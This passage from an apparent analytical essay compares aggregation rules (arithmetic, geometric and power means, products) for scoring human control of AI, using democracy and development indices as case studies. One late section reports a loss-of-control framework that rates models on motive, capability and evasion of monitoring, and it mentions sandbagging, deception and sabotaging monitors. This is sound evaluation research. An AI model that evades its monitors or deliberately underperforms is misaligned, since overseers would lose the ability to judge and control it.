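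But their proposed treaty clause doesn't include the remedy. To use the defence, a state has to show only that its total is above the threshold and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed parameters. A state without logs would have trouble proving the second point, so it might lose the defence even with a high enough total. A state with good logs wouldn't have that trouble, even if its override were weak.

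Masking doesn't change the verdict on the eleven documented operations, because each falls below the borderline system on all five ratings. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese operation inside critical infrastructure in the United States, has the highest total, 0.66. Masking would matter for future systems that states design to pass.

The weights and ratings are illustrative. Nayak and colleagues found no published study in which experts had set weights for these five dimensions. They gave Override the largest weight because the EU AI Act and Red Cross guidance both stress the ability to abort. Their reason doesn't establish that a gain of 0.3 in Audit makes up for a loss of 0.1 in Override, as weights of 0.10 and 0.30 imply. The ratings are uncertain too. The only system that passes is hypothetical, with a total of 0.91. Three instances of a language model rated it independently from the written scales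 and put it at 0.80 to 0.82, below the threshold.

### The Global Index on Responsible AI

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* averages on a much larger scale, rating 135 countries on 38 indicators, one of which is human oversight. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain the calculation in *Global Index on Responsible AI Conceptual Framework and Methodology*.

Thirty-seven indicators, each scaled from 0 to 100, belong to five dimensions such as "Ethics and Sustainability" and "Trust and Safety". Within each dimension, the team sorts the indicators into three groups, averages each group, and combines the averages with fixed weights: 60 per cent for government policy on AI, 10 per cent for the work of civil society organisations, and 30 per cent for enabling conditions such as the rule of law. The raw score is the average of the five dimensions. One more indicator, for government misuse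 of AI, can then reduce that score.

Human oversight is one of four policy indicators in its dimension, so its weight in the raw score is ¼ × 0.6 × ⅕, or 3 per cent. Access to redress, the indicator closest to contestability, also carries 3 per cent. A country that scored zero on both could still reach 94 out of 100 before any deduction for misuse.

The share of a country's electricity that comes from low-carbon sources has the same 3 per cent weight as human oversight, so ten more points for clean electricity make up for ten fewer on oversight. AI literacy has a weight of 4 per cent because its dimension contains three policy indicators instead of four. These weights follow from the number of indicators in each group, and it seems unlikely that anyone on the team would defend the resulting trade-offs if asked directly.

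The weights of 60, 10 and 30 per cent come from an exercise for the first edition, in which each core team member distributed 100 points according to criteria such as relevance and data quality. Paruolo and colleagues use this technique, known as budget allocation, to illustrate how people treat weights as measures of importance. The team gave civil society a low weight partly because data on it are less comparable between countries. That is a sensible reason for caution about the data, but it has no bearing on how much government policy could replace an active civil society.

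Kosovo scores 0 on government policy, the group with the largest weight, but 18.59 overall, which puts it in 103rd place. Tajikistan ranks one place lower with 18.42, even though it scores 10.56 on policy. Kosovo's enabling conditions compensate for its policy score, though the team had to estimate seven of the 15 indicators of those conditions from similar countries.

The deduction for misuse is meant to limit how far high scores elsewhere can make up for it. A country loses 4 per cent of its score if researchers document one kind of unacceptable AI use by its government, such as mass biometric surveillance, and up to 10 per cent for four or more kinds. The Netherlands averages 77.2 across the five dimensions, the highest raw score of any country, but the maximum deduction lowers it to 69.5 and fifth place. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* report acknowledges that a country engaged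 in serious violations may still score relatively well. The index has no similar deduction for a country without human oversight.

Adeleke and colleagues acknowledge this property of their rule, calling arithmetic averages "fully compensatory". A statistical audit recalculated the rankings in dozens of ways, including with geometric averages, which belong to the multiplying rules. Switching to geometric averages altered the rankings more than any other change tested, especially when combined with equal weights for the three groups. Adeleke and colleagues attribute this to the many countries with zeros or very uneven results. The margins of uncertainty they publish for each country's rank leave out the geometric versions, so they don't show how much a rank depends on the choice of arithmetic averages.

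They defend averaging by arguing that responsible AI is a young field in which few countries have built up everything at once, and that averaging remains vital for putting early development into context. This is reasonable for an index that tracks progress. Thirty-one of the 135 countries have no adopted AI policy framework, and a strict multiplying rule could reduce many beginners' scores to zero, hiding their first steps. But the defence applies only to tracking progress. A government would learn almost nothing from the overall score about whether another country has working human oversight, and even the separate indicator covers only laws and programmes.

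### When an average is the right rule

An average is right when the components can substitute for one another at the rate the weights imply. Suppose a bank has staff check an AI agent's refunds, and a third of the errors occur during each of the morning, afternoon and night shifts. Staff catch 90 per cent of the errors in the morning and afternoon, and nobody works at night. The ratings are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.0, the same as System A's, and their average of 0.6 is the share of all errors that the bank catches. If the refunds are of similar size, an error caught in the morning saves as much money as one caught at night. Each shift's weight is its share of the errors, so if half of all errors happened at night, the night shift's weight would be 0.5 and the average would fall to 0.45.

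Even so, the average measures only how many errors the bank catches. If fraudsters find out that nobody checks refunds at night, they will submit their claims then, and the old weights will no longer be accurate.

Averages also suit people who want to follow a general trend. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), statisticians usually combine business surveys to reduce the risk of false signals and to forecast economic cycles better. One survey may dip for reasons unrelated to the wider economy, but when most of them dip together, the economy is probably slowing. A regulator could similarly average ratings of human control across hundreds of AI systems. If the average falls from 0.70 to 0.62 over two years, something is going wrong in many places, and independent errors in single ratings will largely cancel out.

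A flat line is harder to interpret. If every system started like System B and ended like System C, the average would stay at 0.6 while oversight improved from 0.6 to 0.9 and contestability fell from 0.6 to 0.3. The regulator would see this only by plotting each component separately.

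## How Polity and Freedom House add up their components

Many studies of democracy use the totals that Polity and Freedom House publish and ignore the components. Both projects add points to get their totals, so a high rating on one component can compensate for a low rating on another. But the projects rate different things, and their totals hide different failures.

### Polity's two scales

Polity scores countries as far back as 1800 on two scales, one for democracy and one for autocracy, each running from 0 to 10. Its coders sort each country into categories on six components, and a fixed table converts the categories into points. According to the users' manual of the Polity IV Project, five of the components earn points:

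| Component | Democracy points | Autocracy points |
|---|---|---|
| How competitively the country chooses its chief executive | 2 for elections, 1 for transitional arrangements | 2 for heredity or selection by an elite |
| How open the office is | 1 if the executive is at least partly elected | 1 if the office is hereditary, even if the ruler appoints a chief minister |
| Constraints on the chief executive | 1 to 4, with 4 if others have at least equal power | 1 to 3, with 3 for unlimited authority |
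| How competitive political participation is | 3 if competitive, 2 if transitional, 1 if factional | 2 if repressed, 1 if suppressed |
| How the state regulates participation | none | 2 if restricted, 1 if sectarian |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |

The sixth component records whether a country has a settled procedure for replacing its leader, but adds no points of its own. Polity subtracts the autocracy score from the democracy score, which gives a total between −10 and +10.

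Very different regimes can get the same total. One might be a republic where parties compete freely and voters choose the president in open elections, but the president rules without any limits. Another might be a hereditary monarchy where an assembly is at least as powerful as the monarch and political competition is still in transition.

| | Republic | Monarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of chief executive (both components) | +3 | −3 |
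| Constraints on the chief executive | −3 | +4 |
| Competitiveness of participation | +3 | +2 |
| Total | 3 | 3 |

Voters in the republic can replace their ruler but can't restrain them, while the monarchy's subjects have the opposite problem.

Polity's researchers warn about this themselves. They added the combined score to their data because so many users were already calculating it. In their original theory, democracy and autocracy are distinct patterns that can exist side by side in one country, so they advise researchers to test the two scales separately. That wouldn't distinguish the republic from the monarchy, because both score 6 for democracy and 3 for autocracy. But it would help with Systems A, B and C. Suppose an evaluator adds up how far each rating lies above 0.5 and calls this control, then adds up how far each lies below 0.5 and calls this lack of control:

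| | Control | Lack of control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (0.9, 0.9, 0.0) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| System B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| System C (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The difference must be the same for all three because it equals the sum of the ratings minus 1.5. The figures for lack of control show that System A has a serious failure and System B has none, which can't be seen from the difference alone.

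POLITY2, a variant made for statistical work on trends, hides even more. When a country's central government collapses completely, Polity's coders give it a special code, which POLITY2 converts to a "neutral" 0. The manual's example is Lebanon between 1978 and 1986, when the government's authority at times covered only a few blocks of Beirut. A country in that condition gets the same score as one with a functioning government and five points on each scale.

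### Accidental weights

Subtracting one scale from the other also gives different reforms different weights, which nobody seems to have chosen. Suppose a ruling party stops picking the country's leader behind closed doors and starts holding restricted elections. The country loses two autocracy points and gains two democracy points, so its total rises by four. If the elections later become fully competitive, the total rises by only one more, so the halfway step earns most of the credit.

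Polity's scoring gives almost equal weight to the three areas it covers. The choice of the chief executive can move the total by 6 points, and constraints on the executive and participation can each move it by 7. But *Double Take* (Gleditsch and Ward, 1997) analysed the component data and found that the democracy score fundamentally reflects the constraints on the chief executive. The choice of executive and participation were extraneous in the data, although both are central to democratic theory. A researcher who uses Polity's total may therefore think they are studying elections when they are mostly studying checks on presidents and prime ministers.

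Polity's coders disagree most about executive constraints, the component that matters most to the score. In a check of 148 countries that had not changed regime, new coders gave half of them exactly the same total as the previous year's coders had. In 17 countries the totals differed by more than two points, although nothing substantial had happened there. Discrepancies were by far most common in the ratings of executive constraints, which usually differed by one category.

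Several studies found that countries with middling Polity scores were especially prone to civil war. The political scientist James Vreeland objected in 2008 that Polity's coders partly take political violence into account when they classify participation as factional. If so, the finding is partly circular, because violence helps to put a country in the middle of the scale. Polity's researchers reply in their manual that a systematic review strengthened their confidence in the category. Readers cannot check who is right from the total scores alone.

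### Components that are missing

Polity's researchers define democracy by three "essential, interdependent elements": ways for citizens to express their preferences, constraints on the executive, and civil liberties. But they say they do not code civil liberties, and that there is no "necessary condition" for calling a political system democratic. An element does not seem essential if a country can lack it and still count as democratic, so Goertz would presumably want to change either the definition or the formula.

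Polity also leaves out the right to vote. The Center for Systemic Peace, which publishes the data, writes that democracy today necessarily involves universal suffrage, whereas earlier democracies excluded most of the people they governed. Its page on *The Polity Project* says the data leave out parts of the population that are not yet effectively politicized in relation to the central state. This makes it possible to compare 1820 with 2020 on one scale, but the scale can't measure the spread of voting rights, one of the largest changes between those years.

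The US National Research Council reviewed democracy indices for the aid agency USAID in 2008. Its *Measuring Democracy* dates the United States as a democracy from 1796 if contested elections are enough, from 1865 if a country with slavery cannot count as one, from 1920 if women must have the vote, and only from 1965 if Black citizens in the South must have it in practice. Polity has no component that directly measures who may vote, so no component score had to change when women gained the vote in 1920.

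An omitted component is worse than one with a small weight. If suffrage counted for 3 per cent, a lack of suffrage would barely affect the total, but a reader could still find the zero in the component data, which is impossible if nobody rates it. A stricter aggregation rule doesn't help. If an evaluator leaves contestability out of System A's score, as Nayak and colleagues left it out of theirs, the remaining ratings are 0.9 and 0.9. Their average and minimum are both 0.9, and the welfare software looks excellent under any sensible rule.

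Omitting a component is harmless only if it rises and falls with those that remain. Suffrage did not, since in many countries parliaments gained power over governments long before most adults could vote for them.

### Freedom House's 100 points

Freedom House, an American organisation that promotes democracy, uses more components than Polity. The 2026 edition of its annual report *Freedom in the World* (Freedom House, 2026) rates 195 countries and 13 territories on 25 questions, each from 0 to 4. The ten questions on political rights add up to at most 40 points and the fifteen on civil liberties to at most 60, so the maximum total is 100.

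Every question has the same weight in this total, so a point gained for freer trade unions makes up for a point lost on whether voters freely elected the head of government. The one deduction takes up to 4 points, as many as a single question is worth, from a government that deliberately changes the ethnic make-up of a territory to destroy a culture or tip the political balance. Such a government would usually lose points on other questions too, such as those on physical force and equal treatment.

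Freedom House also classifies each country as Free, Partly Free or Not Free, using different weights from those in the total score. Political rights, with ten questions, and civil liberties, with fifteen, count equally towards the status, so each political rights question makes up about 5 per cent of it and each civil liberties question roughly 3.3 per cent. As a result, one country can score higher than another on the total but lower on the figures used to decide status.

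### A Free country without elections

Three of the political rights questions form a group called Electoral Process. A country that gets 0 on all three and full marks on the other 22 loses 12 points and scores 88 in total.

The methodology limits this kind of compensation in one place. The rating for whether freely elected leaders determine the government's policies will not usually exceed the average rating on the two questions about national elections. That rating would then also be 0, which lowers the total to 84.

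Freedom House determines a country's status by converting its points for political rights and civil liberties into two ratings, each from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). It no longer presents these ratings in its findings but still uses the same formula. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, publishes the conversion table for political rights in its *Political Rights Indicator*. Full marks on civil liberties give a rating of 1. Democracy Web's *About Freedom in the World* explains that a country is Free if its two ratings average 2.5 or less, and Partly Free if they average between 3 and 5.

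A country without free elections would find it hard to score well on two more questions: whether the opposition has a realistic chance of winning power through elections, and whether all groups have full electoral opportunities. The table sets the scores for these questions to 0 one after the other.

| Questions rated 0 | Political rights (of 40) | Total (of 100) | Average of the two ratings | Status |
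|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electoral Process only | 28 | 88 | 2.0 | Free |
| Also: elected leaders determine policy | 24 | 84 | 2.0 | Free |
| Also: opposition can win power | 20 | 80 | 2.5 | Free |
| Also: all groups have electoral opportunities | 16 | 76 | 3.0 | Partly Free |

The country loses its Free status only in the last row. It would fail Freedom House's separate test for electoral democracies in every row, but neither the total nor the status would reflect this. For comparison, *US earns its lowest ever score on freedom index* (L'Orient Today, 2026) reports that the United States scored 81 in the 2026 edition. MCC uses the political rights score as one of its measures of country performance, and any country above 17 points passes. The country without elections would pass in the first three rows.

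No such country is likely to exist. The National Research Council compared Freedom House's seven groups of questions across all countries in the 2007 data and found that every pair had a correlation of at least 0.86, and several pairs 0.95 or more. (A correlation of 1 would mean that two groups rise and fall together perfectly.) A government that abolishes elections usually soon restricts the press, the courts and the opposition too. Still, Freedom House did once compensate some countries slightly for lacking elections. Until the 2018 edition, traditional monarchies without parties or significant elections could earn extra points if the ruler consulted the public in some other way.

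The high correlations may also arise because analysts form an overall impression of a country and let it influence every rating. The National Research Council doubted that the ratings were independent for this reason. An analyst who admires a country's courts and newspapers might give its flawed elections a 3 instead of a 1, and no aggregation rule could correct that error.

### Munck and Verkuilen's three challenges

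In 2002 the political scientists Gerardo Munck and Jay Verkuilen published a framework that many later critics have used. It separates three challenges. Conceptualization is deciding what belongs to democracy and how the parts relate, measurement is finding indicators and rating them, and aggregation is combining the ratings. An index can meet one challenge and fail another. For example, its coders may work carefully from a bad definition, or it may define democracy well but add together parts that shouldn't be added.

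Møller and Skaaning (2021), in *Varieties of Measurement*, list the questions that Munck and Verkuilen ask under each heading. One is whether a definition includes too much or too little. Polity's includes too little, because it leaves out suffrage. Freedom House's arguably includes too much, because it counts safeguards against corruption, which the National Research Council suspects may be a result of democracy and not a part of it. Another question is whether an index counts the same thing twice. In Polity, a country with a hereditary ruler loses two points for uncompetitive selection and a third because the office is closed, though these are largely the same fact.

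On aggregation, Munck and Verkuilen ask whether the formula matches the theory of how the attributes relate, which is also Goertz's complaint. They want index builders to justify the rule they choose and then test how much the results change under other rules. The audit of the *Global Index on Responsible AI* did such a test by recalculating the rankings with geometric averages. Munck and Verkuilen concluded that no index at the time handled all three challenges satisfactorily. Polity at least publishes its components along with its formula, so anyone who dislikes the addition can replace it. This is possible for Freedom House only from 2013, when its public data begin to include ratings for individual questions, according to its *FAQ*.

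Munck was much harsher in a later book. Global Integrity, an organisation that measures governance and corruption, quotes his charge that Freedom House showed a "blatant disregard of the challenge of aggregation". Munck also objected that Freedom House lumps many attributes together with little thought about how they relate. This seems a fair criticism of the total. Freedom House does relate two attributes in the note that ties the rating for policy-making to the ratings for elections, but that note covers only one of the 25 questions.

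Vanessa Boese used the framework in 2019 to compare Polity, Freedom House and V-Dem, and judged V-Dem's aggregation to have the best theoretical justification. The choice of formula also affects research findings. *Should We Care More About Data Aggregation* (2019) compared the results of the same kinds of statistical analysis using democracy indices built with different scales and aggregation functions. The shape of the function significantly changed the estimates, because different shapes gave systematically different values to the most and least democratic countries. A study of whether democracy makes countries richer could therefore find a larger or smaller effect depending on the formula behind its democracy index.

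### What the replies defend

Freedom House has answered its critics most fully in a debate about whether democracy is declining worldwide. Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that alarming news may influence the experts who rate countries. They looked instead at more observable measures, such as whether governing parties lose elections and how many journalists are killed or imprisoned, and found little sign of a global decline.

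Gorokhovskaia, in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (2024), replied for Freedom House that easily counted facts can mislead. By one count, 31 journalists were killed in Russia before 2010 and six afterwards. Independent Russian outlets now survive only abroad, yet anyone relying on those figures would conclude that the country's media had become freer. In Nicaragua, two journalists had been murdered since 1993 and two were in prison, but the government had closed 20 independent outlets in one year and seized newspapers' ink and paper. Freedom House gave the country 0 out of 4 for media freedom.

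Gorokhovskaia also denies that the ratings are mere impressions. To change a rating, an analyst must point to a real event or the end of a gradual process, with evidence that it has had an effect. A draft law or a stated intention isn't enough. Other analysts, outside advisers and staff then review the proposal.

This is a good defence of rating many things and of using expert judgement. In Munck and Verkuilen's terms, it concerns conceptualization and measurement, but it does little to justify adding the 25 ratings together. Gorokhovskaia's best evidence comes from separating them. The average total fell from about 62 in the 2000s to 57.9 in 2022, but scores for elections hardly changed, and improved slightly between 2006 and 2015. Freedom of expression, the rule of law and freedom of association accounted for much of the decline. Much of the disagreement with Little and Meng was about what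 goes into the total. Separated this way, Freedom House's data come closer to those of Little and Meng, who also found stable elections and some evidence of worse conditions for the media.

The other common reply is that the indices mostly agree. The National Research Council found them adequate for telling whether a country is solidly democratic, solidly autocratic or somewhere in between. Freedom House similarly argues that measuring freedom is not an exact science, but that North Koreans are clearly less free than Finns. Møller and Skaaning, one of whom helped to develop V-Dem, compared several newer measures and found that most were highly correlated, though some correlations were strikingly low. They concluded that researchers can't treat the measures as interchangeable.

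High agreement for most countries doesn't show that adding is the right rule, because the rule makes little difference when a country's components have similar ratings. A country with 0.9 on every component gets 0.9 whether one takes the average or the lowest rating. The rules give different results for countries with uneven ratings and for small changes, and the National Research Council judged all existing indices "severely inadequate" for tracking small changes. People most need an index in these cases, since a country that is losing its courts while keeping its elections has uneven ratings.

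### Which faults an AI control score would share

Evaluators who score human control of AI by adding and subtracting points will have the same problems. High ratings on some components will offset low ratings on others, and some components will count for more or less than anyone intended. Changing the formula won't help evaluators detect a component that nobody rated.

They could also let one strong impression influence every rating, as the National Research Council suspects Freedom House's analysts do. A polished dashboard, for example, might lead them to rate the appeals process too highly. One precaution is to have different people rate different components, without seeing each other's ratings.

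Some of the indices' problems arise because democracy is hard to measure. Polity's coders have to judge the limits on a nineteenth-century ruler from scarce historical sources, and Freedom House's analysts can't hold a test election to check whether votes are counted honestly. People who evaluate an AI system can often test the controls directly, by pressing the stop button, planting errors for the reviewers to find, or filing an appeal. AI control should therefore be easier to measure than democracy, at least where the operator allows such tests.

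Compensation, however, could do more damage in a score for AI control. Freedom House's sum works tolerably well because countries with good elections usually have good courts and newspapers too, so a high total rarely hides a zero. There appear to be no comparable figures for the components of AI control, and there is less reason to expect high correlations. The engineers who build a log and a stop button may have nothing to do with the office that handles appeals, and a company can pay for the log and the button without setting up an appeals process. A system like System A could therefore be quite ordinary, even though a country like the one in the table above is very unlikely to exist.

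Copying Freedom House's practice of starting from last year's ratings would also be risky. The practice keeps scores comparable when institutions change slowly, but a software update may make an AI system's ratings wrong long before anyone sees an incident that would justify changing them.

However, the note that caps one rating by others is worth borrowing. Staff can't undo an error that nobody has noticed, so an evaluator could cap a system's reversibility rating at its rating for noticing errors. A system with an excellent undo function (0.9) and almost no monitoring (0.1) would then get 0.1 for reversibility. The cap keeps an undo function that staff could rarely use from inflating the overall score, even if the evaluator then averages the ratings.

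## Products, geometric means and the range between mean and minimum

An evaluator who thinks that control disappears when any one safeguard is missing can multiply the ratings instead of adding them. The product of n ratings is

x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ

and the geometric mean is the n-th root of that product:

(x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ)^(1/n)

Taking the root of the product returns the result to the scale of the ratings. System B, rated 0.6 on everything, has a product of 0.216 and a geometric mean of 0.6.

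| | Arithmetic mean | Product | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A (0.9, 0.9, 0.0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| System B (0.6, 0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 0.216 | 0.60 |
| System C (0.9, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.60 | 0.162 | 0.545 |

The missing appeals process, which doesn't show in the average, now determines System A's score. System C loses a little because its ratings are uneven. The product and the geometric mean rank systems in the same order when the systems have the same number of components, because taking a root never changes which of two numbers is larger.

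A weighted geometric mean raises each rating to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for oversight, reversibility and contestability, System C scores 0.64 and overtakes System B. Evaluators still have to justify their weights, because the weights can change the ranking. System A still scores 0 as long as contestability has any weight.

### A zero on an essential component

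Besides their framework for judging democracy indices, Munck and Verkuilen built an index of their own for a United Nations report on Latin America. Munck and Verkuilen (2016), in *Trazendo de volta a mensuração*, a translation of their 2003 conference paper, explain why they chose to multiply:

electoral democracy = suffrage × clean elections × free elections × elected offices

They argue from democratic theory that each of the four components is so fundamental that a regime without it is not a democracy. The components also form a system, so each one matters only in combination with the others. Soviet-type regimes let every adult vote, but voters had no choice of candidates, and the offices they filled did not hold real power. Universal suffrage therefore contributed nothing to democracy there, and multiplying its score by zero reflects this. Munck and Verkuilen compare this to production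 in economics, where a missing input can stop all output.

Suppose a country has universal suffrage, clean voting and elected leaders, but bans a major party. On Munck and Verkuilen's scale, it gets 0.25 for free elections and 1 for each of the other three components. The product of these ratings is 0.25, while their average is 0.81. If the country bans every party except the ruling one, the product falls to 0 and the average only to 0.75. Munck and Verkuilen admit that letting a single zero reduce the whole score to 0 is a hard standard, and they give a zero only in extreme cases with convincing evidence.

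The argument depends on every component being necessary. The earlier demolition robot rates 0 for reversibility, so its product is 0 even though people control it. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes a weighted geometric mean of ten abilities, including embodiment, the ability to act in the physical world. With a plain geometric mean, a software agent that rates 0 for embodiment would score 0 overall, however well it plans or writes code. An evaluator can avoid such results by multiplying only the necessary components. V-Dem combines a multiplicative term with an average.

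Munck and Verkuilen applied four rules to the same 288 yearly ratings of Latin American countries between 1960 and 2002. The average score was 0.92 with the arithmetic mean, 0.91 with the geometric mean, 0.84 with the lowest component and 0.82 with the product. The order of the ratings hardly changed, and most were near the top of the scale under every rule.

This agreement between aggregation rules may not last, because components that move together in one period can diverge in another. Munck and Verkuilen measured how closely their components moved together with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that is close to 1 when components rise and fall together. It was 0.95 for 1960 to 1985, when dictatorships usually suppressed all the components at once, and 0.23 for 1990 to 2002. By then every country in the data had full suffrage, but some elections were much cleaner and freer than others.

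### How the number of components changes the result

A product of ratings below 1 shrinks as components are added. Three ratings of 0.9 multiply to 0.73, five to 0.59 and ten to 0.35. A system rated 0.9 on each of ten safeguards would therefore score lower than one rated 0.4 on a single safeguard. Products are only comparable between systems rated on the same number of components.

The product also can't exceed the lowest rating, and is usually below it. System C's product is 0.162, although its lowest rating is 0.3. A score below every rating would make sense for the probabilities in a series system, but not for control ratings.

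The product has one advantage over both means, which is that adding easy items cannot raise it. Suppose the welfare office behind System A opens a poor complaints line, rated 0.1. The product is now 0.081 and the geometric mean is 0.43. Adding the seven easy items from the earlier example, each rated 1.0, leaves the product at 0.081 but raises the geometric mean to 0.78.

This happens because a geometric mean still lets high ratings compensate for any low rating above zero. If one of ten ratings is 0.1 and the rest are perfect, the score is 0.1^(1/10), or 0.79. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) calls the rule "partially non-compensatory" for this reason. Compensation is proportional, so with equal weights, doubling one rating makes up for halving another. System C's oversight rating could fall from 0.9 to 0.45 and its contestability rating rise from 0.3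 to 0.6 without changing its score of 0.545.

If the other ratings are perfect, the lowest rating with which a system can reach a pass mark t is

t^(1/weight)

With equal weights and a pass mark of 0.8, the two means compare as follows:

| Number of components | Lowest passing rating, arithmetic | Lowest passing rating, geometric |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 10 | none | 0.11 |

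The geometric mean always excludes a zero, but with ten components it passes a system whose weakest safeguard barely exists.

### Trade-offs near zero in the Human Development Index

The Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income, is the best-known index to have switched from averaging to multiplying. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) replaced the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean in 2010, and Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2026) still describes the geometric version. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, which Rodríguez wrote on behalf of the office that produces the index, explains the change. A country that has just suffered an HIV epidemic should put more emphasis on health than before, but in an arithmetic mean, a gain in health counts the same however bad health is.

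In *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the economist Martin Ravallion (2011) objected to the trade-offs that the index's new formula implies. He calculated that an extra $0.51 of annual income per person would make up for losing one year of life expectancy in Zimbabwe, compared with about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that raised Zimbabwe's annual income by 52 cents per person and shortened lives by a year would therefore have improved its score on the index.

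The geometric mean responds to proportional changes. Zimbabwe's income rating was close to zero, so a tiny gain was a large proportion of it. The same can happen with ratings of control. Suppose a system rates 0.9 for oversight, 0.9 for reversibility and 0.01 for contestability. If the operator improves its almost useless complaints form enough to double contestability to 0.02, oversight can fall to 0.45 without changing the score.

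Rodríguez had already answered an earlier version of the objection, arguing that if scarcer things count for more, trade-offs will inevitably be extreme where one rating is far below the others. A little income does expand people's options far more in a very poor country than in a rich one. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that the old average had allowed too much substitution. But Ravallion thought this replacement was the wrong choice, since an index by the economist Satya Chakravarty also limits substitution and has less objectionable trade-offs. A later article, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, found that Chakravarty's indices do have more sensible trade-offs, but that the Human Development Index produces more sensible rankings.

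Ravallion's objection is hard to dismiss for human control. Few people would accept half as much oversight in exchange for raising contestability from 0.01 to 0.02. The geometric mean correctly prevents other ratings from offsetting a zero, but when a rating is just above zero, it lets trivial improvements in that rating offset serious losses in others.

### The Legacy Score's stress test

Sarker (2026), in *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI*, applies a geometric mean to a set of ratings that includes human oversight. The proposed Legacy Score estimates how well an organisation's AI decision system would keep working after the people who designed it have left:

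(K × G × H × A × F × J)^(1/6) × (1 − P)

The six ratings are knowledge retention (K), governance (G), human oversight (H), adaptability (A), learning from feedback (F) and jurisdictional fidelity (J), which means applying the law of the right place. P is unresolved risk, such as outdated rules or known harms that nobody has fixed.

In a stress test with invented numbers, Sarker sets five of the ratings to 0.9 and unresolved risk to 0.1, then lowers human oversight from 0.9 to 0. For comparison, an alternative score uses the arithmetic mean of the six ratings. Sarker reports the first and last rows below, and the others follow from the formulas:

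| Human oversight | Geometric score | Arithmetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 0.3 | 0.674 | 0.720 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.690 |
| 0.01 | 0.383 | 0.677 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.675 |

With no human oversight, the arithmetic score is still 0.675. But most of the difference between the two rules appears only when oversight is close to zero. At an oversight rating of 0.3, which would worry most regulators, the geometric score is about the same as the arithmetic score for an organisation with no oversight.

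The test's result was guaranteed because the test only calculates two formulas. Sarker states that the simulation is not evidence about real organisations, and leaves for future studies the hypothesis that the geometric version identifies weak dimensions more reliably.

The formula also implicitly gives unresolved risk extra weight by placing it outside the root. Raising unresolved risk from 0 to 0.1 lowers the score by 10 per cent, while reducing oversight from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers it by less than 2 per cent. Contestability isn't among the six ratings, although a separate list of rules in the same paper calls for a meaningful way to challenge automated decisions.

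### Multiplying dangers instead of safeguards

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, which scores AI models on their own behaviour, also multiplies its ratings, but they measure dangers:

loss-of-control score = motive × capability × evasion

Motive is how far a model pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, capability is its ability to do serious harm, and evasion is its ability to get past monitoring. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* borrows the idea of combining these factors from criminology, where some theories explain harmful conduct by a combination of motivation, ability and weak control. People can still control a model that has bad motives and great ability if it can't evade monitoring, so one low rating is enough to make the whole score low.

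In a product of safeguards, one low rating raises the alarm. In a product of dangers, one low rating cancels it. An evaluator can see the effect by turning the ratings of Systems A, B and C into gaps, where each gap is 1 minus the rating:

| | Product of safeguards (higher is better) | Gaps | Product of gaps (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0.1, 0.1, 1.0 | 0.010 |
| System B | 0.216 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.064 |
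| System C | 0.162 | 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.028 |

The order is reversed. System A now looks safest, because its small gaps in oversight and reversibility keep the product low despite its total lack of contestability. Multiplying gaps is right if harm requires all the safeguards to fail together, as with independent barriers in parallel. If the failure of any one safeguard is enough to cause harm, as it is for a claimant who needs an appeal, the safeguards should be multiplied instead.

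A product of danger ratings is especially vulnerable to ratings that are too low. Suppose a model's true ratings are 0.5 for motive, 0.7 for capability and 0.6 for evasion, so its score should be 0.21. If it hides its skill during testing and gets 0.1 for evasion, the score drops to 0.035. This is a realistic worry, since two of the framework's tests are meant to detect models that deliberately underperform.

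Averages inside each factor can hide dangers too. Evasion is the average of five ratings: situational awareness, deliberate underperformance, deception, persuasion and sabotage. A model that could always sabotage its monitor but had none of the other skills would score only 0.2 for evasion. If any one of these skills is enough to get past the monitor, the highest of the five ratings would be a better measure than their average.

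The 13 models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17. These scores look small partly because each is the product of three numbers below 1. The corresponding geometric means, about 0.39 and 0.55, look much less reassuring but contain the same information.

There is some evidence that the score predicts behaviour. The researchers tested the models in 400 simulated cases where a model could pursue harmful goals while a monitor checked its actions. The models' scores had a correlation of 0.84 with their average failure rates, and the correlation across individual models and scenarios was 0.57. This supports the ratings more than it supports multiplying them. A case counted as a failure only if the model both carried out the harmful action and evaded the monitor, so the outcome already required several dangers at once. A sum of the same three ratings might also have correlated well with the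 failure rates.

Multiplying the dangers together also helps in choosing remedies, because halving any one factor halves the score. The researchers left capability alone because reducing it would make a model less useful. Training Qwen3.5-27B against its worst motives lowered its failure rate in the simulations from 32 to 25 per cent. Telling the monitor which kinds of evasion to expect lowered it further, to 22 per cent.

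### The power mean

The arithmetic and geometric means belong to one family, the power means. To calculate a power mean, the evaluator raises each rating to a power p, averages the results, and then reverses the power:

((x₁^p + x₂^p + … + xₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The power mean with exponent p is the arithmetic mean when p = 1. The formula is undefined at p = 0, so the geometric mean is used there, because the result approaches it as p approaches 0. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the number of ratings divided by the sum of their reciprocals. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest rating. The lower the exponent, the less a high rating can make up for a low one.

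| Exponent p | System A | System B | System C | Nine ratings of 1 and one of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
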